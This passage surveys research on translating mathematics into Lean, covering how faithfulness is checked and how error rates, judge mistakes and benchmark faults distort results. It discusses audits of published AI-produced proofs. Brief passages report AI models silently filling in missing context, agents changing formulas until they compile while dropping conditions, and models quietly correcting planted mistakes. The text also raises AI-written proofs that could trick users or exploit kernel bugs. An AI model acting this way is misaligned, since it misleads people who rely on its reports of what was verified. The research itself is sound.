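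Models also tend to fill in missing context without mentioning it. Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text from 85 examples, leaving too little information to tell whether the translation was faithful. Astra recognized this in only 28.2% of cases. With the context, it correctly judged both a faithful and an unfaithful version in 96.9% of the examples. A prompt that asks a model to check a formula should therefore include the definitions and conventions that the sentence relies on.

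Once a reader has found an error, a label can help them repair it. Wang and colleagues designed the 28 error types in *FormalRx* so that every error belongs to exactly one. Errors that fit no specific type go into fallback types for the premises, the conclusion or a supporting definition, which locate the error but don't explain it. A specific label is more useful. For example, "misplaced precedence" suggests adding brackets to turn `f 1/2` into `f (1/2)`.

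Reviewers can also use labels to decide what to look for. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) classifies the mistranslations found in a Google DeepMind collection of mathematical statements in Lean. In 103 cases, or 35%, the writer had overlooked how Lean represents numbers or operations, such as its truncated subtraction. A reviewer can search for many of these patterns without understanding the theorem. Another category covers mistakes in the source text, which a reviewer can't find by comparing the formula with the text because a faithful translation reproduces them.

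### Choosing a check

All these checks are incomplete because a solver can only compare formulas with each other, not with what the text was meant to say. Dai and colleagues define the meaning of a task description as the set of inputs and outputs that the user intends, and point out that only the user knows this set. If a grammar or a second model first turns the text into logic, the result is another translation, which may also be unfaithful. Checking ends only when a person accepts a formula, a reading or a set of cases as what the text was meant to convey.

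The best choice depends on what is available:

| What is available | What to do | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted formula | Try to prove each formula from the other; if that fails, look for a case that separates them | Whether the trusted formula is right |
| Only the text, in short and regular sentences | Compare the formula with the readings that a grammar allows | Whether the writer intended that reading |
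| Only the text, in ordinary prose | Translate it independently in different forms, and compare phrase by phrase with the context supplied | Errors that all the translations or readers share |
| A user who can answer questions | Find cases on which the candidate formulas differ, and ask about those | Errors that all the candidates share |

After a definite verdict from the prover, only the goal and the axioms used in the proof need checking, because the proof holds whatever the other axioms mean. Prover9 prints the axioms it used as part of the proof, and there may be only five or six of them in a puzzle with 35 premises. If the goal and these axioms are translated faithfully, the conclusion follows from the text. After an Uncertain verdict, every premise needs checking, because the translation could have lost information in any of them.

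Questions to the user work best when they concern the boundaries of a rule. If a user confirms that 5 is positive and −5 is not, both x > 0 and x ≥ 0 fit the answers. Only a question about 0 can distinguish the two formulas, and a program will generate that question only if its candidate formulas give different results for 0.

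## Measuring how often a pipeline mistranslates

To estimate a pipeline's error rate, researchers run it on a sample of texts, have competent readers compare each formula with its text, and calculate the share of formulas that are unfaithful. Because readers are slow, researchers often use a program or a language model instead, and any mistakes in the automated comparison then affect the estimate. Faulty benchmarks and the wording of the texts distort the estimate further.

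### The gap between compiling and fidelity

The compile rate is easy to measure, but it can be badly misleading. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested translation systems on statements from graduate mathematics textbooks. Kimina, a 7-billion-parameter model, had the highest compile rate, 27.3%, but only 2.3% of its outputs both compiled and passed a check of their meaning, the second-worst result in the test. ReForm, a model of similar size, compiled only 19.0% of the time, but 9.8% of its outputs passed both tests, the best result.

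*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap with 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. The books contain no Lean, so there were no reference formulas. An output was accepted if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the text.

Seven of the eight systems had one attempt at each statement. The eighth was an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could look up names in Mathlib, ask another model for a draft and revise its work in response to Lean's error messages. The figures are percentages of the statements, and the last column gives the part of the gap that consists of real translation errors:

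| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Herald | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3 | 13.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2 | 57.7 | 29.5 | 23.8 |

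To measure the agent's real errors, three human reviewers, working blind, read all 67 of its outputs that compiled but failed the judges' test. By majority vote, they found 54 unfaithful. For the other systems, newer models classified the rejections.

One expert also read a random sample of the agent's accepted outputs and found 67 of 70 faithful. Combining the two audits gives a better estimate than the acceptance rate:

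- Of the 131 accepted outputs, about 125 were faithful and 6 were not.
- Of the 67 rejected outputs, 13 were faithful and 54 were not.
- The other 29 outputs did not compile.

About 138 of the 227 outputs (61%) were faithful. Given the small sample of accepted outputs, the true figure is probably between 57% and 63%. Users would only use outputs that compiled, and about 30% of those had the wrong meaning.

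Human reviewers also make mistakes. On 69 rejected outputs from this agent and another system, any two reviewers agreed only 70–75% of the time. Later checks in Lean showed that a majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful outputs. One omitted the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

Some of the errors would make a statement impossible to prove, while others would make it trivial. One exercise is to show that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the agent's conditions but doesn't contain the identity. The agent's version therefore can't be proved. The errors of the seven other systems, however, included tautologies and statements with contradictory conditions,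 which are easy to prove. Zhang and colleagues don't sort the errors by whether a proof exists, so their totals can't be used to test the claim that mistranslations usually end in an unprovable goal.

### When most rejections are the judge's mistakes

A judge has two error rates. Let f be the share of faithful outputs that it rejects, and m the share of unfaithful outputs that it accepts. The agent's audits suggest a little over 9% for each. If a share e of a system's compiling outputs is unfaithful, then the share of rejections that are real errors is:

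```
      e(1 − m)
--------------------
e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f
```

With f and m both at 10%, the formula gives these results for 1,000 compiling outputs:

| Unfaithful outputs | Unfaithful and rejected | Faithful but rejected | Measured error rate | Share of rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 34% | 79% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 18% | 50% |
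| 10 | 9 | 99 | 11% | 8% |

The same judge makes a very poor system look better than it is and a very good one look much worse. It would still rank the systems correctly, provided f and m were the same for all of them.

Zhang and colleagues seem to have observed the situation in the last row. They gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. Astra's output compiled for 94.3% of the statements and Opus's for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, which is older than both models and was the only judge this time, accepted 83% for each model and rejected 54 compiling outputs in all.

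Agents running Opus 5.5 classified each of the 54 rejections using Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classifications. They found only 4 translation errors, one by Astra and three by Opus. They attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defective textbook statements, and 7 to one or the other.

This review missed 10 of the 57 errors when Zhang and colleagues tried it on the 69 rejections that people had labelled. It also flagged 4 of the 12 outputs that the human majority had judged faithful, although Lean confirmed that two of those four were errors. Opus was also reviewing its own work. But some of the evidence against the judge, GPT-5.2, doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's output and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two statements equivalent. One pair was identical word for word, and GPT-5.2 scored one copy 10 and the other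 2.

Repeating the grading would not have helped much. After five more gradings of each output, 37 of the 50 mistaken or doubtful rejections still stood. GPT-5.2 also treated defective source statements inconsistently. Two textbook statements about compact products of spaces are false when one of the spaces is empty. Opus added the missing condition, and GPT-5.2 rejected the result. Astra translated the false statements literally and received 10 out of 10. For a false statement about rotations, GPT-5.2 instead accepted Opus's repair and rejected Astra's literal version.

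### Errors among the accepted outputs

The four errors are a lower bound because reviewers checked only the outputs that GPT-5.2 had rejected, not the 189 per model that it had accepted. Astra and Opus may therefore mistranslate more than about 1% of statements.

GPT-5.2 seems to have missed only a tenth of the agent's errors. If it missed the same share of these models' errors, fewer than one error per model would remain among the accepted outputs. But the agent is a weaker system, and a stronger model's remaining errors are probably harder to notice. If GPT-5.2 caught only one in ten of Opus's errors, the three known errors would imply about 27 more among the accepted outputs, or 14% of those outputs.

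Reading a random sample of accepted outputs would narrow the range. If careful readers checked 60 and found no errors, an error rate of 5% or more would be unlikely, because at a 5% error rate the chance of drawing 60 faithful outputs is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

Judges also need testing on the kind of text they will grade. Patel and colleagues found that CriticLean, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for this task, was right 83% and 86% of the time on two older test sets, but only 75% of the time on graduate-level statements. Judges can differ in strictness too. *FormalScience*, a 2026 study of translating science into Lean, compares GPT-4.1-mini with a smaller Qwen model in its robustness analysis. For the two strongest translators, in more than 95% of the disagreements GPT-4.1-mini accepted an output that Qwen rejected. The measured error rate would therefore have depended on which judge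 the researchers used.

### What compiler feedback repairs

Many systems show the model Lean's error messages and let it try again. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) examined which errors this removes. They had DeepSeek V4-Pro translate 186 problems from ProofNet#, Poiroux and colleagues' corrected version of ProofNet, once without feedback and once with up to three retries. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each output with the reference formula. If an output didn't compile, Claude judged whether it would have the right meaning once the code was fixed.

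| Result | One attempt | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles and has the right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles but has the wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Has the right meaning but doesn't compile | 61 | 41 |
| Fails both tests | 14 | 4 |

Retries raised the number of fully correct outputs by 36. They fixed 23 outputs that had the right meaning but didn't compile, 14 that compiled but had the wrong meaning, and 2 that failed both tests, but they also made 3 correct outputs wrong. Most of the gain therefore came from repairing code. Two other methods each fixed 23 of the 61 outputs that had the right meaning but didn't compile. One of these methods drew four translations and kept the first that compiled.

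Errors of meaning fell from 16 to 10, with 14 of the original 16 disappearing and 8 new ones appearing. Lean reports no error when a formula compiles, so its messages are unlikely to explain why the 14 disappeared. Differences between the two runs, or inconsistent verdicts by Claude, could explain many of those disappearances.

Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they ran their agent with every combination of its three tools. On average, access to Lean's error messages raised the compile rate by 49.3 percentage points but the acceptance rate by only 27.2. The other 22.1 points, nearly half of the gain, were outputs that compiled and failed the test of meaning. With error messages as the only tool, the results for the 227 statements changed as follows:

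| | No tools | Error messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 54 | 203 |
| Accepted | 45 | 127 |
| Compiled but rejected | 9 | 76 |

With error messages, the number of faithful outputs rose greatly, but a formula that compiled was less likely to be faithful. The judges accepted 63% of compiling outputs, down from 83% without tools. In the study by Dai, Yan and Lin, the corresponding share rose from 86% to 93%.

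The difference may come from how much repair the models had to do. GPT-5.2's first attempts failed to compile for 76% of the statements, compared with 40% for DeepSeek's, and the agent could take up to 24 steps. When the agent had error messages, the judges accepted 83% of the runs that finished within two steps but only 11% of those that took 19 or more. Difficult statements take longer, so the length of a run may not be the cause, but a model that keeps changing a formula until it compiles has many chances to drop a condition. Letting the agent look up names as well reduced the number of outputs that compiled but were rejected from 76 to 57, perhaps because it had to guess less.

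The choice of judge can also decide whether feedback appears to help. Dai, Yan and Lin scored the same outputs with GTED, a program that compares the structure of two formulas. Retries raised the share of correct outputs from 51.1% to 70.4% according to Claude, but the share stayed at 44.1% according to GTED. Models often rewrite a formula in an equivalent form to satisfy Lean, and GTED penalizes this. In one case, GTED gave two formulas a similarity of 0.143 out of 1 when they differed mainly in whether a function type was written with an arrow or a quantifier. Claude's verdicts are probably more accurate here, but no human expert checked them.

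### The same mathematics in different words

Benchmarks usually contain one wording of each theorem, but users write in many styles. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025) tested two models and found that rewording a statement without changing its meaning can affect whether the translation compiles and whether it is faithful.

In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) studied why rewording a statement can change its translation. They tested seven models using 60 rules that each change one feature of a sentence, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". They report that the translations before and after rewording were equivalent in only 19–56% of cases. That range is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They count a pair as different if either translation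 fails to compile, but both translations compiled in only 7–21% of cases for the four models whose compile rates they list.

The pairs in which both translations compiled are more informative. The two translations were nearly always equivalent, and on ProofNet# most pairs were identical in structure. Rewording mainly caused failures that Lean reports, such as writing `SimpleGroup` instead of Mathlib's `IsSimpleGroup`. A user would notice these failures, unlike a change of meaning. But a compile rate measured on one wording may not hold for another.

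A benchmark of correct texts also cannot show what a model does with an incorrect one. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small edits to written theorems and proofs, many of which introduced mistakes. For instance, where a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16, so that Lean can expose the mistake. The seven models they tested often restored the original content instead. Such a model, if used to check an argument, could correct a mistake unnoticed and let the argument pass.

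### Faults in the benchmarks

Poiroux and colleagues found 118 faulty reference formulas in ProofNet's Lean 4 versions, 31.8% of the collection. A perfect translator scored by equivalence with the collection's references would get only about 68%. The faulty references would not affect results from human readers, who compare the output directly with the English text.

Some faults survived the correction. In the study by Dai, Yan and Lin, only two problems had the wrong meaning both before and after retries, and in both the reference was wrong. One problem is to prove that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is not an integer. The reference instead adds n copies of 1/(n + 2), for a total of n/(n + 2). It also allows n = 0, where the sum is the integer 0, so the reference is false as well as unfaithful.

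The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues covers more benchmarks, but its 4,833 warnings don't give an error rate, since they include repeats and code that may be harmless. The 398 machine-certified findings are real faults, but they are limited to those a program can prove. ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems, accounts for 208 of the certified findings, mostly because its files contain axioms that a prover could cite instead of proving anything. The full version of FormalMATH has 141 certified findings in 5,560 problems.

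Programs of this kind can't detect most errors of meaning, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to look for such errors in 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Its alarms can help people choose what to read first, but counting them would greatly overestimate the number of errors.

Faulty statements distort the scores of provers as well as translators. Unprovable statements lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 unprovable statements with certified faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise the score, and the provers the researchers tested did worse on ProofNet# than on the weakened originals.

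The two effects can cancel out. The table shows how many problems three imaginary provers would solve in a benchmark of 100, if they solve 20%, 60% and 90% of sound problems:

| Benchmark | 20% prover | 60% prover | 90% prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sound problems | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| 90 sound, 10 impossible | 18 | 54 | 81 |
| 90 sound, 10 trivial | 28 | 64 | 91 |
| 90 sound, 4 impossible, 6 trivial | 24 | 60 | 87 |

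In the last row, a tenth of the benchmark is faulty, yet the middle prover's score is exactly right, while the weakest prover's is four points too high and the strongest's is three points too low. Correcting the benchmark could therefore raise one prover's score and lower another's. Readers also need to know which version of a benchmark a paper used. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and found that papers often don't say which one they used.

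### What a report should state

No single percentage can describe a pipeline's reliability. A report should give at least these five figures:

| Figure | How to measure it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Compile rate | Divide the outputs that compile by all the texts attempted | Hiding texts for which the system produced nothing usable |
| Audited fidelity | Have people read random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs, and give the sample sizes | Treating compilation or a model's grade as proof of meaning |
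| Abstention rate | Count the Uncertain verdicts, and separate them from time limits and errors | Making a cautious system look accurate because it seldom answers |
| Precision of definite verdicts | Divide the correct True and False verdicts by all True and False verdicts | Hiding wrong answers in an overall accuracy figure |
| Judge error | Estimate f and m from the human audit, separately for each system | Counting the judge's mistakes as the translator's |

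Precision is best reported with the abstention rate, because a pipeline can raise its precision by answering less often, as GPT-4 did with Prover9 on FOLIO. A project that only translates statements gives no verdicts, so it needs only the other three figures.

The human audit takes the most effort, and it has to cover the definitions behind a statement as well as the statement itself. An AI auditor can make a first check. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes a prompt for this, with instructions to look for subtle errors in the definitions, test them on special cases, and try to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem.

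Auditors could also find out, with little extra work, what effect each error has. For each statement they find unfaithful, they could run a prover on the statement and on its negation. A proof of the statement would show that the error could have led to a false proof, and a proof of the negation would show that it made the goal impossible to prove. If the prover found neither, the effect would remain unknown. The studies of Lean translation described here report how many statements are wrong, but not how many errors have each effect.

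## Judging a published theorem that was checked by computer

An error rate describes a pipeline, but someone who reads that a theorem "was checked in Lean" has a single result to judge. The November post on Xena proposes four questions to ask first, particularly if an AI wrote the code. Its author is the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). The questions appear here as Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes them, with typical faults and checks added:

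| Question | What could be wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?" | The code proves a different theorem | Read the statement and the definitions it relies on |
| "does the code compile?" | Lean has not accepted the proof | Build the project with the same version of Lean |
| "does the code prove the theorem as stated?" | Other code changes the meaning of a symbol or adds an axiom | Compare the result with a separate file that contains only the statement, and list the axioms |
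| "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?" | The kernel accepted an invalid step | Run independently written checkers |

Programs can do most of the checking for the last three questions, although compiling may need a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own machine didn't have enough memory for the 13 million lines. Buzzard declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

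A project that compiles can still mislead readers. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls code that tries to trick the user "malicious" and includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. For both, it recommends Comparator, which checks that the proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate, trusted file.

Kernel bugs are rare, but they do occur. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof because of a bug, and an older version of an independent checker accepted it because of an unrelated bug. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit such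 a bug without being asked to.

Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents, applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files prove. AI agents also read the files and pages to get this count, so it may not be exact.

### The papers that OpenAI released in October

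On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). About 45% came with some Lean code. Counting problems instead of papers, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 problems had a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers had still not been through all four tests, but he saw no reason to expect any to fail.

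Buzzard found that about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is not the conjecture but Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. The translation and proof of Corollary 5.4 may therefore both be correct. But a reader would be wrong to take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean has checked the conjecture. To avoid that mistake, the reader has to find the main theorem in the code and match it to a numbered result in the paper.

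It matters which parts of a paper were formalized, because the unformalized parts are less certain. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

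A large collection can also contain statements that are wrong. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated much of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. Meta claimed in its paper to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one of these books, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find a single formalized statement in it without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems.

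Readers who don't know Lean depend on someone else to have read the statement. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman believes Lean-verified claims but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority". Such readers can at least ask who compared the statement with the paper, and whether that person also read the definitions.

### Is a proof evidence that the statement is right?

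For some theorems, such as the classification of finite simple groups, most of the work in judging a computer-checked proof is reading the definitions. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers. By the classification theorem, each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of this theorem in 2026.

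The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and wrote that "by far the strongest evidence" for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

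When Lean accepts a proof that every finite simple group is on the list, that is good evidence that no slip in the list's definitions has left a group off. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, contains a slip and describes some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean would not accept a proof of it.

The proof is much weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier. If the definition of one family were loose enough to include every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. If the definition of "simple" were too strict, the theorem would cover fewer groups than it should. Karazoupis's weakened Goldbach conjecture also had a valid proof, but that was no evidence that the statement was right.

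The length of a proof gives some reassurance, since a trivial statement seldom needs hundreds of thousands of lines. But an AI can write a long proof of an easy statement, and a slightly weakened classification might be nearly as hard to prove as the real one. For example, the definition of a sporadic group might list properties that a few other groups share. Proving further facts about the definitions would be a better test, because a definition that is too loose would probably fail it. Each sporadic definition should fit exactly one group, with the published number of elements, and the groups in each family should have the sizes given in textbooks.

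### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes proof

Even when the formal statement matches the published theorem, the argument printed in the paper may not be the one Lean checked. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the result applies to a fluid with an outside force acting on it, and that OpenAI published a Lean formalization with it.

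Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the written proof with the Lean code. One comparison concerns Lemma 8.6, about a function F on a torus, which here is a square with opposite edges joined. N stands for the rate of change in a fixed direction, and φ is the function with average zero for which Nφ = F. The lemma limits how large φ and its derivatives can be:

```
Paper:  size of φ up to its m-th derivatives
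        ≤ constant × size of F up to its (m+4)-th derivatives

Lean:   size of φ up to its m-th derivatives
        ≤ constant × size of F up to its (m+5)-th derivatives
```

The difference comes from how the two arguments add up a series. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and larger pairs give finer waves. To get φ, we divide each wave by a number that can be as small as about 1/(1+|k|), where |k| is the size of the pair. This division uses up one of the four extra derivatives, and the other three leave terms no larger than about 1/(1+|k|)³.

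The number of pairs at distance r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. With one fewer derivative, it would behave like the sum of 1/r, which is infinite. The Lean proof instead uses a more general result that leaves terms of about 1/(1+|k|)⁴. Their sum is also finite, but the argument needs a fifth derivative.

The Lean estimate is therefore weaker than the one in the paper. It was still strong enough to prove the theorem, since Lean accepted the complete proof.

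The other comparison concerns a step in showing that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds an integral using only the size of the difference between the solutions, whereas the Lean bound also involves how quickly that difference changes in space. To prove its bound, the paper cites a known theorem about the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same transform.

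Bastounis and colleagues give a small example of why such differences matter. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors.

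Bastounis and colleagues show that Lean's acceptance of the code for OpenAI's theorem doesn't certify the written proof, because the code departs from that proof in at least two places. They don't dispute the theorem, writing that the code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right.

They call these departures mistranslations, but people who formalize proofs by hand make similar changes on purpose. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes a sphere packing project in which the formalizers replaced a technical part of the published proof with a more direct argument for the same claim. A mathematician who needs only the blow-up theorem can rely on the Lean proof once somebody has checked the statement, but one who needs the four-derivative bound from Lemma 8.6 has to check the paper's own argument.

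### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI could translate all mathematical text faithfully, because doing so is harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Their argument uses an imaginary textbook. The author lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one of them, p. The polynomial contains a variable n and at least nine others. The author then makes two definitions and a claim:

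- n₀ is the least natural number n for which the equation p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
- r is 1/(n₀ + 1).
- Obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n₀ does. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no n₀ for the claim to refer to. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the claim in that case, so it has to find out whether n₀ exists.

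No program can always decide whether there is a value n₀ of n for which a given polynomial equation has no whole-number solution. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that, for any program, there is a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. For that equation, n₀ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

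Even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide whether a program stops on every input. It could test the inputs one by one and report any on which the program runs forever, but if there were none, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the device would work either.

They then make the definition of n₀ more complicated to get harder versions, measuring difficulty by the number of nested limits a solution needs. The halting problem needs one, because a program can guess "never stops" and change its answer if the program under test stops. The answer is eventually right, but nobody can be sure when it has become final. The textbook example needs two limits, and the harder versions need three, four and so on, so no fixed number is enough for all of them. When the paper claims that faithful translation is "harder than any computational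 problem", "any" covers only problems that a finite number of limits can solve.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on requiring the translator to refuse when n₀ doesn't exist. A translator could instead make the existence of n₀ part of the statement. Let S be the set of values of n for which the equation has no solution:

```
Default value:   let n be the least member of S, or 0 if S is empty,
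                 and let r = 1/(n + 1); then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

Explicit claim:  S has a least member n, and if r = 1/(n + 1),
                 then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1
```

A careless translation into Lean would produce the version with a default value, because Mathlib's function for the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, S is empty and Lean still accepts the proof. The version with an explicit claim is false in that case, so nobody can prove it. The translator can write this version without knowing whether S is empty. That question must then be settled in the proof, and mathematicians already know that no program can decide every mathematical statement.

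Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the author took the existence of n₀ for granted and never asserted it, so the explicit version changes the meaning. Philosophers have disagreed about similar sentences. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that a sentence about "the present king of France" is false because there is no such king, while P. F. Strawson argued in 1950 that it is neither true nor false. Russell's reading seems better for checking mathematics because it exposes the unproved assumption.

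The result also applies only to a translator that must answer correctly for every text, by either translating it faithfully or refusing. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", or one that handles every text mathematicians are likely to write. Human translators face the same limit. The more practical warning is that Lean may accept a translation that hides a missing object behind a default value, and this doesn't depend on the hardness result.

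### How the Lean community checked the Riemann hypothesis

Readers of a published theorem need to settle what one statement means. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had done this before the proof existed. The hypothesis concerns where the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. Levent Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines on 20 November 2026. Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis was older, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the release, so the statement could not have been tailored to the proof.

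Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the definition. In simplified notation, it is:

```
For every complex number s:
    if zeta(s) = 0,
    and s is not -2 * (n + 1) for any natural number n,
    and s ≠ 1,
    then the real part of s is 1 / 2
```

The second condition excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Lean's conventions matter in three places:

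- Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the known zeros appear as `-2 * (n + 1)`, which starts at −2.
- The zeta function has no value at 1 on paper, but Lean requires one. The condition `s ≠ 1` keeps this junk value from affecting the statement.
- `1 / 2` means one half here because the real part of s is a real number. With natural numbers, Lean would round it down to 0.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, addressing Buzzard's four questions one by one. Experts in Lean and number theory had already checked the statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code.

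To check that the code proved this statement and not a similar one, members of the community wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Readers therefore need to understand only the short statement above and trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, rather than search 17 million lines for a changed definition.

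Several checkers also accepted the proof. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is consistent. Sutherland ran the checks with help from Claude Code, an AI agent from the company whose model had helped find the proof, but published the files and commands so that others can repeat the checks.

None of these checkers would notice a faulty definition of the zeta function that made the hypothesis too easy. Besides the experts' reading, a further test by Sutherland, which KIberblick describes, gives some protection. Sutherland combined the proof with independent Lean versions of two known results, by Guy Robin and Jeffrey Lagarias. Each shows that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about sums of divisors. Lagarias's inequality is:

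```
σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · ln(H)    for every whole number n ≥ 1
```

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, H is 2.45, and the right-hand side is about 12.83.

The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, so its meaning doesn't depend on how Mathlib defines that function. If a faulty definition had made the formal hypothesis trivially true, deriving the inequality from it would have been as hard as proving the real hypothesis. The checkers accepted both inequalities.
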